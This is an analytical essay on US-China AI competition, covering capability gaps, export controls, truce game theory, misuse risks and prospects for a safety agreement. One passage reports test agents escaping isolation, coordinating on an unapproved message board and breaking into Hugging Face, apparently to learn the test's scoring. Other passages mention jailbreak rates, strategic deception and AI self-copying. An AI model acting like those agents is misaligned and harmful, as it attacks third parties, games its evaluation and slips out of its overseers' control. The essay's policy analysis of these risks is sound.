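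Percentages also cause confusion, because a gap of a few per cent can mean a lag of several months. China Daily, a state newspaper, put the gap at around 3 per cent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Epoch's four-month gap was only eight points, or about 5 per cent of a leading model's score.

Estimates from late 2026 largely agree on how far China trails the US in AI. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the gap at six to seven months, and Rodriguez's *China's AI runs on American chips* puts it at six and a half months. Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reports that it could grow to nine months. Graylin's estimate of two to three months is therefore too low, though a six-month lead is still short.

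A short lag does not show that China could take the lead. ChinaTalk compares Chinese laboratories to a cyclist who saves effort by riding behind the leader. The laboratories can train on American models' answers, copy techniques that already work and read American research. ChinaTalk estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without that help.

Benchmarks are also a poor measure of how useful models are in practice. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, but they think GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do much of the coding that customers pay Anthropic for. If so, Chinese models have become far more useful even though the measured gap has not closed.

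### A race without a finish line

Even a lasting lead might not amount to victory. The American law professors Arbel and Tokson point out in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that the space race had a clear end, when astronauts planted a flag on the Moon, and that AI has none. A country could make its lead permanent only by conquering its rival, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it into submission. In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern challenges supporters of a race to say which of these they intend. If an American laboratory built AGI a year before China, the government could sabotage Chinese projects, bomb them, sell China the technology or simply enjoy a year of rapid growth. He suspects that most governments would end up with some easier stopgap, and that the rival would then catch up.

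Arbel and Tokson also argue that racing ahead speeds up the follower. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 and revealed little about how it worked, but everyone else could see from its success that the approach was worth pursuing. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Chinese companies also use distillation, training one model on another's answers. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

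The two professors admit that some technology does not spread this way. For decades, a few countries have kept their lead in stealth aircraft, and the Dutch company ASML has kept its lead in the machines that print the finest chips. Both technologies depend on factories and on practical knowledge that engineers never write down. Frontier AI runs on chips from ASML's machines, so the capacity to make its hardware spreads more slowly than ideas about AI, which spread within months.

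In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official now at Stanford, argues that the United States and China are competing in several areas at once: frontier models, computing infrastructure, the spread of their technology abroad, and AI in robots, factories and weapons. The United States could lead in advanced services while China leads in cheap models and machines. Kahl calls this an asymmetric form of bipolarity and thinks it is more likely than victory for either side.

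Spending and official plans support his view. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Transformer notes that AI+, China's main national AI plan, does not mention AGI and focuses on using AI across industry. That approach may prove more effective. The Internet Governance Project's *Running a race looking backwards* (2026) cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who found that countries gain power from a new technology mainly by using it throughout their economies, not by inventing it.

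A lead still has some value. AISI points out that defenders with access to the strongest closed models get a few months to repair their systems before open models acquire the same hacking skills. An attacker with the same lead would have those months to break in. A temporary lead therefore brings temporary benefits, unless the leader can use it to gain permanent control.

### AI that speeds up AI research

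People who believe in a decisive advantage think it would come from AI that can do AI research, because each model would help build the next one faster. A small lead might then matter. If capability doubles every six months, a country six months ahead has AI twice as capable as its rival's. If automated research cuts the doubling time to one month, the same lead makes its AI 64 times as capable.

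The follower would speed up too, once its own models reached that level. If progress later slowed for lack of chips or electricity, the follower would close most of the gap. The leader would therefore have its greatest advantage for a limited period, and would have to use it to do something irreversible.

Some evidence suggests that AI progress sped up in 2026. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations said on his podcast, *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, that the leading laboratories all use their own models to write much of the code for the next generation. His guest Chris McGuire, who worked on the export controls in the Biden White House, thought this might already be widening the gap with China. AISI said the April jumps in AI models' hacking ability were among the largest it had seen.

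But broader measures show progress that is fast, not explosive. Scores on Epoch's index rose about 10 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and about 13 points a year from then to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. The gap with China isn't a clear sign of explosive progress either. AISI found that it was shrinking up to the middle of 2026. If it has grown since then, as Ahmed suggests, export controls and a crackdown on distillation could explain that just as well as self-improving AI could.

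Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns, because each further step in capability takes a much larger increase in compute. Mallaby argues that even a sudden leap in the laboratory would reach the economy slowly. A law firm that wants to use a powerful model, for example, still needs its clients' consent, protection against hackers and a new way of working. An army might move faster than a law firm, but it would still have to test and deploy whatever the AI designed.

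Nuclear weapons make a decisive advantage harder to achieve. Many Chinese nuclear systems are not connected to networks, so superior hacking might not disable them. Graylin adds that the American nuclear monopoly lasted just four years, though the comparison is imperfect because an atomic bomb, unlike AI, does not help design its successor. Still, a half-year lead would become decisive only if AI progress accelerated far more sharply than anyone has yet measured and the leader could stop a nuclear-armed rival from retaliating. Neither can be ruled out with superintelligence, but a government that plans around them is relying on developments it has not seen.

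### Have export controls backfired?

Graylin and Triolo's claim that export controls backfired combines two questions: whether the controls held back Chinese AI, and whether they created a Chinese chip industry that would not otherwise exist.

The October 2022 rules apply to foreign factories as well as American ones, because Washington claims authority over any advanced AI chip made with American technology. The first Trump administration had used the same approach against the Chinese company Huawei in 2020. In 2023 officials closed gaps in the rules, and in January 2025 the departing Biden administration proposed a worldwide system. According to Brookings' *Ball game's over*, the system sorted countries into close allies with free access, rivals under a near-total ban, and a large middle group that would need licences and face quotas. The second Trump administration chose not to enforce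 it.

The controls have deprived China of a great deal of compute. Kahl estimates that American companies control roughly 70 per cent of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies about 10 per cent. Rodriguez puts the American advantage at 16 to 1. McGuire said on Mallaby's podcast that Huawei, China's closest equivalent to Nvidia, would produce about 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even on the most generous assumptions.

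The United States has sixteen times as much compute as China but leads by only about half a year, which seems to support the essay. There are two likely reasons the lead is so small. If each step in capability requires a doubling of compute, a 16-to-1 advantage is only four steps. Chinese laboratories also save compute by following American ones. A defender of the controls would reply that without them, China would be closer or ahead.

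McGuire makes the strongest case for that view. He says DeepSeek did not surprise him, because a developer could still build a good model in early 2025 with fairly few chips. The controls constrain China more each year because frontier models require more chips. Huawei's best chip is about five times worse than Nvidia's, and on Huawei's own plans it will be 17 times worse in two years. He thinks that by 2027 or 2028 China might not have enough compute inside the country for a frontier training run of reasonable length. He believes the Chinese executives who complain that they lack compute. His argument does not depend on an intelligence explosion. He wants the largest possible lead, and he believes that a lead of 18 to 24 months would outweigh any Chinese skill at putting AI to use.

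The forecast must account for large gaps in the rules. McGuire said that Chinese companies could legally train models on American cloud services, and Mallaby asked whether this was a "total negation" of the policy. McGuire largely agreed, but noted that Washington could in principle cut off a cloud customer, whereas it cannot cut off access to a chip after it is sold. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) reports that smuggling is thought to be widespread, with Malaysia and Singapore as alleged routes.

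China has clearly tried harder to build its own chip industry. Gradient Flow's *Why AI Efficiency Outruns Hardware Shortages* notes that Chinese buyers imported $30.9 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2024 to stockpile it before further restrictions, and that the Chinese toolmaker Naura is taking business from American suppliers. But Beijing had made chips a national priority in its Made in China 2025 plan, seven years before the main export controls, so the controls can't account for the whole effort. If McGuire's figures for Huawei are right, the effort hasn't closed the gap either. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) concluded that the United States had gained a commanding lead in several areas but might not keep it.

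The evidence so far suggests that the controls slowed China and also pushed it toward self-reliance. This fits what Triolo told WIRED better than what he and Graylin wrote in the essay. The controls would fully backfire only if Chinese chips became good enough to replace American ones, and that has not happened.

American policy has become a mix of containment and trade. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with export rules, and in July it reversed the decision. In December it agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, then Nvidia's second most powerful AI chip. When McGuire spoke in 2026, Washington seemed to have approved some sales, but he didn't think any H200s had arrived. He expected that they eventually would, and that these sales alone could give China about as much computing power as the chips its own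 factories make in a year. He called the policy incoherent because the administration also promises, in its AI Action Plan, to deny such chips to adversaries. Defenders of the sales think they earn money for American companies and keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

### Close races and truces

Goldstein and Salib accept, for the sake of argument, that the winner of the race might dominate the world, but they still conclude that a close race is a reason to stop. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish should run if the opponent is at mile zero, but if both runners are at the starting line, they should agree to cancel the race.

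Suppose winning is worth W to a country, losing is worth −L, and a truce is worth zero. If the country has a chance p of winning, racing is worth pW − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive only when p is greater than L/(W + L). If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, each country needs a better than 75 per cent chance of winning to prefer the race. Two equal rivals have a 50 per cent chance each, so both prefer a truce.

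If one country is clearly ahead, with a 90 per cent chance of winning, racing is worth 0.6W to it, and it no longer wants the truce. The country behind badly wants one, and its rival will suspect that this is partly to gain time. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the leader was more willing to pause only because it could do so without losing the prize.

Goldstein and Salib show that equal rivals prefer a truce to a race, but this doesn't mean the rivals would keep one. Players in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, yet each is tempted to cheat. Similarly, a country that secretly broke the truce might raise its chance of winning to 90 per cent. They try to reduce this temptation with a joint laboratory that stays ahead of every national one, and with openness about each country's best models.

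The premise looks weaker in late 2026 than it did after DeepSeek's success. An American official who sees a six-month lead and 16 times the compute may be more inclined to think the United States is close to winning. Whether that is correct depends on whether a six-month lead could give a decisive advantage, which is disputed. If it could, the United States is far ahead. If it could not, the race has no prize of the kind Goldstein and Salib describe, and the case for a truce has to rest on the dangers of racing.

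A lead can also be a reason to slow down. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has argued that democracies can slow their AI development only by as much as they lead China. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. If the United States always wants a larger lead, it will never use one for safety. ChinaTalk argues that slowing down would harm the United States less than most people assume. If American companies held back each new model for six more months, for example, Chinese laboratories would have to wait six more months to learn from it.

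### Who promotes the race narrative?

American companies have talked about a race with China for years, often when they wanted government funding or less regulation. Transformer, drawing on research its reporter co-wrote, traces this back to 2017, when China announced its aim to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year, OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that American limits on facial recognition would help Chinese rivals. In 2024, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that a California bill on safety testing would let China take the lead.

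Officials and researchers also promoted the idea. In 2021, a commission created by Congress and chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt called for much more military spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Under Biden, the belief that AGI would bring a decisive advantage spread through a network of think tanks, several of which received money from the foundation Open Philanthropy. Transformer discloses that its main funder is the same foundation, now called Coefficient Giving.

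People can use the story of a US-China race to argue for almost any policy. Anthropic cites the race as a reason to restrict chip sales, while Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, White House adviser David Sacks used the model to argue for light regulation, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Someone else could have used it to argue for stricter controls or a truce.

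This history is a good reason to check claims about China from companies seeking contracts or lighter rules, but it does not show that the claims are false. Transformer accepts that some of the people who make these claims believe them. A company can also profit from a correct warning.

China's actions are better evidence of whether it is racing. Several Chinese executives say they want to build AGI, but their companies have far less money than their American rivals. Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models, had raised about $2 billion by the time of Transformer's report, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. The Chinese government has not pooled the country's chips for a single project, which it would probably have to do in a serious attempt to reach AGI first. Chinese companies are competing hard with American ones, but there is little public evidence that their government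 is racing for a decisive advantage. It could still start, and a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai complained that Washington's talk of "global dominance" made it harder to argue for safety in China.

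## Do the two countries face dangers that neither can handle alone?

Graylin and Triolo's warning about non-state actors applies whichever country leads the AI race, because the threat of retaliation may not deter a group that has little to lose or that nobody can find. Supporters of cooperation also point out that AI crosses borders. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and software that an AI system writes in one country can shut down a hospital in another. They conclude that neither government can protect its people just by policing its own territory.

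The two countries need to cooperate against a danger only if one country's safety depends on precautions that the other has to take. Some dangers cross borders without meeting this condition. Both countries suffer from fraudulent emails, for example, but each can teach its own bank clerks to spot them.

The United States and China depend on each other to handle some dangers because Chinese AI models are only months behind American ones. American companies can refuse to help a hacker, but within months that hacker may get the same help from a Chinese open-weight model. China depends on American laboratories because they usually build the most capable systems first, and so are the first to find out what can go wrong.

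### A joint paper by American and Chinese experts

The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. In a collection of essays, some of its members examined the argument that the two countries face common dangers. Kyle Chan set out the dangers in *AI risks from non-state actors*, and one American and two Chinese participants replied.

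Chan is concerned with "malicious uplift", the extra harm that people can do with help from AI. He lists seven forms of misuse: cyberattacks, deepfakes, phishing (messages that impersonate someone the victim trusts), biological and chemical weapons, collecting data to choose targets, planning attacks, and autonomous weapons such as small drones. He is particularly worried about biology, because tools that speed up the search for new medicines could also help someone make a pathogen deadlier or more contagious.

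The case for cooperation is much stronger for some of these dangers than for others. A contagious pathogen that escapes in one country will reach the other regardless of its laws, so each country needs the other to monitor its own laboratories. Phishing is closer to ordinary crime, and each government can do a lot about it at home. Qi Haotian, one of the Chinese participants, suggests ranking threats by how much AI adds to a person's skills, how fast the harm spreads, how hard it is to trace, whether it involves a sensitive field such as biology, and how weak the local authorities are. A single deepfake does limited harm, he writes, but deepfakes become dangerous in a coordinated campaign against a fragile society.

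Chan proposes that the two countries adopt common safety guidelines for the models they release. Otherwise criminals can practise "safety arbitrage" by using whichever country's models have the fewest restrictions. He also wants the countries to share information about people who try to misuse AI, including examples of what those people asked the models to do. Finally, he proposes an emergency line in case a group attacks one country while posing as the other.

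Exchanging information would be difficult. Companies would have to give a rival government records of what their users typed, and the two governments often disagree about who is a criminal. Chan acknowledges that they have shared only limited police information on terrorism, cybercrime and drugs.

The common guidelines have a larger gap. Chan wants models to refuse dangerous requests, but people who run an open-weight model on their own computers can remove its restrictions. None of the four participants proposes a rule for deciding when a model is too dangerous to publish, and the Chinese replies suggest why agreement would be hard. Zheng Lefeng wants to keep the most dangerous capabilities away from non-state actors. Qi opposes "broad limitations on capability diffusion" because they could hold back poorer countries. Both positions are reasonable, but they conflict when the same model is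 useful to a poor country's hospitals and to a terrorist group.

Zheng compares the problem with keeping nuclear weapons away from terrorists. Governments did this by controlling critical materials, making each state responsible for the companies and people on its territory, and agreeing that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. The United States and China could copy the last two measures, but AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium. Compute comes closest, since few organisations have enough of it to train a frontier model. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, others can run it with far less compute. Zheng thinks a deal between the two countries would help only if it led to a wider one, because criminals would move to whichever country had the weakest rules.

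Michael O'Hanlon, the other American participant, agrees with Chan's proposals but doubts that they are enough. Laboratories and computers are hard to monitor from outside, and governments have never agreed on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention. He suggests screening people who seek access to advanced DNA-making tools. He also thinks such measures will work only if the major powers stop preparing to use new technology against each other, so he ends by calling for China and Taiwan to settle their dispute.

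### Misuse and loss of control

In their essay, Graylin and Triolo put misuse first and dismiss the fear of "evil AI". There is good evidence that misuse is a serious danger. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), an article in Foreign Affairs, cites US government tests of R1-0528, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1. The model accepted malicious instructions 12 times more often than leading American models. Standard jailbreaks, tricks that get round a model's safety controls, produced harmful answers 94 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for similar American models. The model is old and one of the two competitors ran the tests, but bias alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

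Loss of control has been much harder to dismiss since July 2026. OpenAI was then testing the hacking skills of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company whose website distributes open-weight models, including many Chinese ones. METR, a research group that tests frontier models, published its findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

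OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers because doing so seemed useful for their task. They caused harm without hating anyone, though the essay is right that a machine that hates people is an unlikely danger. This was only one incident, which began in a test of hacking skills, and it doesn't show that AI systems will pursue long-term plans of their own.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). If the agents had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, Chinese investigators might have traced the intrusion to an American company's systems. For about a week, nobody at the company could have told them that it was an accident, and after that they would have had to take OpenAI's word for it.

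Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, had warned about this kind of confusion a month earlier. She wrote in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) that governments may find it harder to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack as AI systems become more autonomous. An incident channel would help only after the government responsible knew that something had gone wrong, so developers have to get better at noticing what their own agents are doing before a warning system can work.

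Deterrence fails even more completely against an AI agent than against a terrorist, because an agent has no life or freedom to lose. But its developer has a known location, assets and a government that can punish it. In that respect, loss of control is easier to manage than misuse, at least while a few known companies run the most capable systems. Holding developers accountable also makes each government responsible for the behaviour of its own laboratories, which is simpler to ask of a rival than help in chasing criminals.

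The two dangers also overlap. O'Hanlon mentions the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's fear that a superintelligent AI could manipulate someone into releasing a lethal virus. Stronger security around model weights protects against both thieves and an AI that tries to copy itself elsewhere. But some remedies for misuse do nothing about loss of control. Chan's proposal to exchange the names of suspects would not have helped Hugging Face, and the proposed guidelines on what a model may tell its users probably would not have either. Chan's other proposal, the emergency line, is useful for both dangers.

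Developers may also be making slower progress on loss of control than on misuse. The Beijing organisation Concordia AI tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. A May 2026 headline in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. A plan that follows the essay's ranking could therefore put most of its effort into preventing misuse, where developers are already making progress.

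### What China says and does about AI risk

Chinese leaders have only recently started to talk about these dangers. AI Safety in China noted that official summaries of the main sessions at China's World Internet Conference in late 2025 barely mentioned AI and did not discuss its safety. It concluded that warnings about frontier AI there still came mainly from experts.

In July 2026 Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) reports that he called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems, and for measures to prevent malicious use and keep AI "always under human control". *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) reports that he presented AI governance as a task for the whole world. He also objected to "overstretching" national security, a complaint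 about American restrictions, so his concern for safety did not mean he accepted Washington's terms.

Chinese scholars are more specific. Xiao singles out AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons, and says that small groups or even individuals may soon be able to do what once required a state laboratory. Her colleague Sun Chenghao adds loss of control over advanced systems and the difficulty of understanding how large models work. He wants the two countries to see themselves as "co-risk bearers" as well as competitors. Both wrote partly to persuade Americans to cooperate. Their essays show that Chinese experts can discuss these dangers openly, but reveal less about what Beijing would give up to reduce them.

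China has built several institutions for AI safety. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the China AI Safety and Development Association, which started in February 2025 and calls itself China's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* reports that the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 language models in July 2025 and found biological and chemical risks in most of them, and signs that several might deceive people strategically. In a new safety framework published that September, the authorities warned that AI might copy itself beyond human control and that open models make misuse easier to spread.

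Chinese regulators had long cared mostly about politically sensitive content. The popularity of OpenClaw, an agent that can browse the web and use databases without supervision, gave them a more practical reason to worry. AI Safety in China reports that CNCERT, the national cybersecurity response centre, now gives separate advice on OpenClaw to ordinary users, companies, cloud providers and developers. At the Shanghai conference, Concordia's founder Brian Tse told Sixth Tone that many experts thought threats were developing faster than society's defences. China's AI regulator warned in September about loss of control and the use of AI in biology, according to a headline in Concordia's newsletter.

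Chinese companies have been slower to disclose their safety work. China Daily reports that 17 have made voluntary safety commitments through an industry alliance, and 13 have signed commitments on agents. CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, has run safety tests since 2024, and ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a new round that covers coding models, smartphones and tools for securing agents. Yet only five of China's ten leading developers published any safety test results alongside a model in the past year, according to a Concordia count reported in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026).

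A foreign government can't distinguish a company that tests its models carefully but publishes nothing from one that does no testing, so the American estimate of Chinese safety depends heavily on what Chinese companies choose to reveal. Chinese safety research is growing faster than disclosure. Thorbecke, again citing Concordia, reports that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026.

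American companies are better on safety on average, though not all of them are good. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic its highest grade and failed three companies: China's DeepSeek, America's xAI and France's Mistral. The grades are partly a matter of judgement, because the institute campaigns for stricter limits on AI and uses a panel of reviewers, but they don't support the idea that only Chinese companies are careless.

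### Which safety knowledge can the two countries share?

Governments worry that helping a rival make its AI safer will also make that AI more capable, and sometimes it does. For example, training models on people's ratings of their answers teaches them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, but it also makes them more useful. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) identifies four risks of joint safety work: it could advance dangerous AI everywhere, help the rival more than one's own country, reveal secrets, or let the rival do damage, for example by hiding a weakness in shared software.

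They then compared four kinds of work. Research on verification and on common protocols seemed the safest to share, while shared infrastructure and methods for testing models carried more risk. They did not measure the benefits, which matter just as much because there is no need to share knowledge that is harmless but useless. The table lists their points about leakage beside the likely benefits of each kind of knowledge.

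| Knowledge | Benefit of sharing it | What a rival could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Common definitions of an AI incident | Modest, but other reporting depends on them | Almost nothing |
| Reports of actual incidents | High: others can look for the same failure, and a victim can tell accident from attack | Some knowledge of security weaknesses |
| How to organise a safety test | High: each side can understand the other's results | Little |
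| Techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities | High: tests miss fewer dangers | Better models, and a guide to dangerous abilities |
| Filters and limits on what agents may do | High: they could stop both criminals and runaway agents | Little about how the model works, though some about how to get past the filter |
| Model internals and weights | High for some safety research | The model itself, or the methods used to build it |

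The two countries could safely discuss some details of testing but not others. Suppose they want to know whether AI helps an untrained person with dangerous laboratory work. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* suggests that they could discuss how to run such a study securely and which harmless experiment can stand in for the dangerous one. They would not share their techniques for getting the most help out of a model. Bucknall and colleagues give an example of why these techniques are sensitive. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. The instruction helps testers see the most that a model can do, but it also makes the model more capable for anyone who uses it.

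Incident reports are probably the most valuable information that the two countries hardly share. A useful report could explain what an agent did, which safeguard failed and whether the developer has contained the agent, without giving the technical details of the break-in. Thorbecke reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he sometimes wonders what would have happened if his company hadn't disclosed the July attack. Most public incident databases rely on news stories, so they miss incidents that companies don't disclose. The two governments would first need to agree on what counts as an incident, or each would report only the events that embarrassed the other.

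Shared computing is harder to justify. Bucknall and colleagues consider an international research cluster, which resembles Graylin and Triolo's proposed CERN for AI. A partner could use the cluster to build more capable models as well as safer ones, although this would be easier to notice on a shared machine than at home.

The usual precedent is from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both countries benefited if neither had an accident or a rogue officer. The early locks were also simple enough to explain without revealing how American weapons worked.

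Filters and permission limits for AI agents resemble these locks because a developer can add them without changing the model, whereas training methods shape what the model can do. The United States also did not need anything in return from the Soviet Union, because a Soviet accident could have started a war that killed Americans. An American laboratory that found a reliable way to contain its agents would have a similar reason to share it with Chinese developers, provided the method did not also make their agents more capable.

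### Who pays for safety?

Thomas Greminger, who heads the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, thinks a shared sense of threat may be enough to bring Washington and Beijing together. In the centre's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), he points out that rival states have worked together on the ozone layer, infectious disease, climate change and nuclear proliferation. Climate change is an awkward example, because nearly every government accepts the danger, yet they have spent decades arguing over who should pay to reduce it. Governments could have similar arguments over AI safety, because it requires money and, more importantly, time.

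Suppose a safety measure uses 3 units of a country's resources and gives both countries a benefit worth 2 units. If both countries take the measure, each gains 4 units and uses 3, for a net gain of 1. If only one does, it loses 1 unit and the other gains 2. If neither does, both get 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so each country is tempted to leave safety to the other. Basic research that anyone can read works somewhat like this.

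Restrictions on dangerous models work differently. If criminals always choose the least restricted model, one country's restrictions achieve little without the other's. Suppose each country gains 4 if both adopt restrictions and nothing if only one does, and loses 3 by adopting them. If its rival adopts restrictions, a country now nets 1 by doing the same and 0 by free-riding, so the game becomes a stag hunt. A country that adopts restrictions alone loses 3, so it should adopt them only if it is at least 75 per cent sure that the other will too. If the danger grows until joint protection is worth 12 to each country, it needs to be only 25 per cent sure.

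Some safety measures are worth taking whatever the rival does. OpenAI has good reasons to stop its agents from attacking other companies even if no Chinese lab does the same, because it has to answer to the victims and to the American government. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Thorbecke quotes, expects "self-interest" to drive both countries' decisions on safety. Self-interest is enough to motivate precautions that mainly protect the country taking them, but not restrictions on open-weight models if most of the victims live abroad.

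How far safety work sets a country back also depends on what its rival does. A month of extra testing does little to a country's position if the rival is testing as well, but much more if the rival uses the month to get ahead. Sheehan warns that leaders who can't see what the other country is doing will assume that it has sacrificed safety for speed. In the stag hunt above, that assumption is enough to stop both countries from doing the extra testing, even if both are willing to do it.

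Thorbecke therefore thinks each government should try to learn what the other fears and what it is doing about it, since she considers trust unrealistic. Chinese developers could start by publishing the safety tests they already run. This would give American officials some evidence that China is more likely to do its share than they had thought. Chinese officials need the same kind of evidence about American laboratories, and the attack on Hugging Face gave them a reason to think those laboratories less likely to do their share.

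## Would either side use an agreement to gain an advantage?

Neither government can see clearly how careful the other is with AI, and many people in both capitals suspect that the rival would sign an agreement to get ahead. The rival might secretly break the agreement while the other country kept it, or it might comply fully and still gain because the terms favored it. Inspections help against cheating but not against lopsided terms.

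Suppose the United States is six months ahead and the two countries agree to stop training more powerful models. If each freezes at its current level, the United States keeps its lead for as long as the agreement lasts. If they agree on a common ceiling at the current American level, American laboratories stop at once, while Chinese laboratories continue for six months until they catch up. So even if neither side cheats, American critics could be right to object to a common ceiling, and Chinese critics could be right to object to a freeze.

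### The American case

Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg make the fullest American argument against an agreement in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), which the National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish think tank, published in July. Dodge is a researcher there, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They want the United States to deny AI technology to China and its allies as broadly as possible, and to develop its own as fast as it can.

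Sean Durns, a foreign affairs analyst, made a shorter case in *No to an AI armistice with China*, published in the Washington Examiner. He probably wrote it before Trump returned to office in January 2025, because he describes H.R. McMaster as a national security adviser "during the Trump administration", as if there had been only one, and says China began rounding up American agents "roughly a decade and a half ago" (the roundup began in about 2010). If so, the article came before Graylin and Triolo's essay and can't be a reply to it. Dodge and Hochberg do not discuss that essay either.

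Dodge and Hochberg say that China favours arms control for AI partly because it is behind and gains if everyone else slows down while it speeds up. Even if both countries kept to a pause, China might benefit by using the time to build up its chip industry. Dodge and Hochberg want Washington to exploit chokepoints, such as chipmaking machines that only the United States and its allies can supply. They cite estimates that these chokepoints have a half-life of five to ten years. Taken literally, these estimates mean that American leverage would shrink by 13 to 24 per cent during a two-year pause.

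But it would shrink just as fast without a pause. The United States would give up the chance to use those two years to turn better hardware into a lasting advantage. That is a large sacrifice only if a decisive advantage is possible. A pause would also leave Chinese laboratories with fewer American advances to copy.

The paper's central argument is that AI arms control is a "category error", a mistake about what kind of thing AI is. Arms control treaties usually set a numerical limit, such as a maximum number of missiles, and let each side count. Dodge and Hochberg object that AI is a general-purpose capability rather than a class of weapon, and that countries compete over the compute, chip factories, talent and energy that go into it. A lawyer, a scammer and a biologist could all use the same model, and an inspector counting equipment would see no difference. A government that promised to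 cap the military power of its AI might therefore have to cap much of its civilian industry as well.

One reason to doubt this argument is that Dodge and Hochberg say the inputs to AI are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings", yet want Washington to control many of those inputs through export rules. If officials can track advanced chips well enough to keep them out of China, they can probably count many of the chips that a treaty would limit. According to a note in the paper, Claude 4.7, an AI model, wrote most of the section containing their argument from a conversation with one of the authors, but that is no reason to reject it.

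The two positions are at least partly compatible. Export controls stop chips at a border and need no help from Beijing, whereas a compute ceiling requires someone to know what Chinese companies do with the chips they already own. The paper acknowledges that the current controls leak. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking to use such chips through cloud services. Developers also keep finding ways to get more out of the same compute, so a fixed ceiling would restrain capability less each year. The category error argument complicates the design of a limit on training, but it is a much stronger objection to a treaty that tries to count "AI weapons".

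Dodge and Hochberg also think that the overlap between civilian and military AI makes collaboration dangerous. They cite Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. Some countries that received help in those years later used it in weapons programmes. India, for example, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor supplied by Canada, with heavy water from the United States. This is a good argument against a CERN for AI, which would spread knowledge on purpose, and it also counts against some of Graylin and Triolo's academic exchanges. It gives little reason to oppose limits, because neither army gains anything new from a treaty under which both countries train smaller models.

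China might also find it easier to cheat than the United States would. Dodge and Hochberg expect American companies to obey a treaty because American law would enforce it, but they expect the Communist Party to make sure that Chinese companies violate it. Durns doubts that American spies could detect the cheating after losing so many agents in China. He also thinks officials in Washington who have committed themselves to an agreement are reluctant to admit that it is failing.

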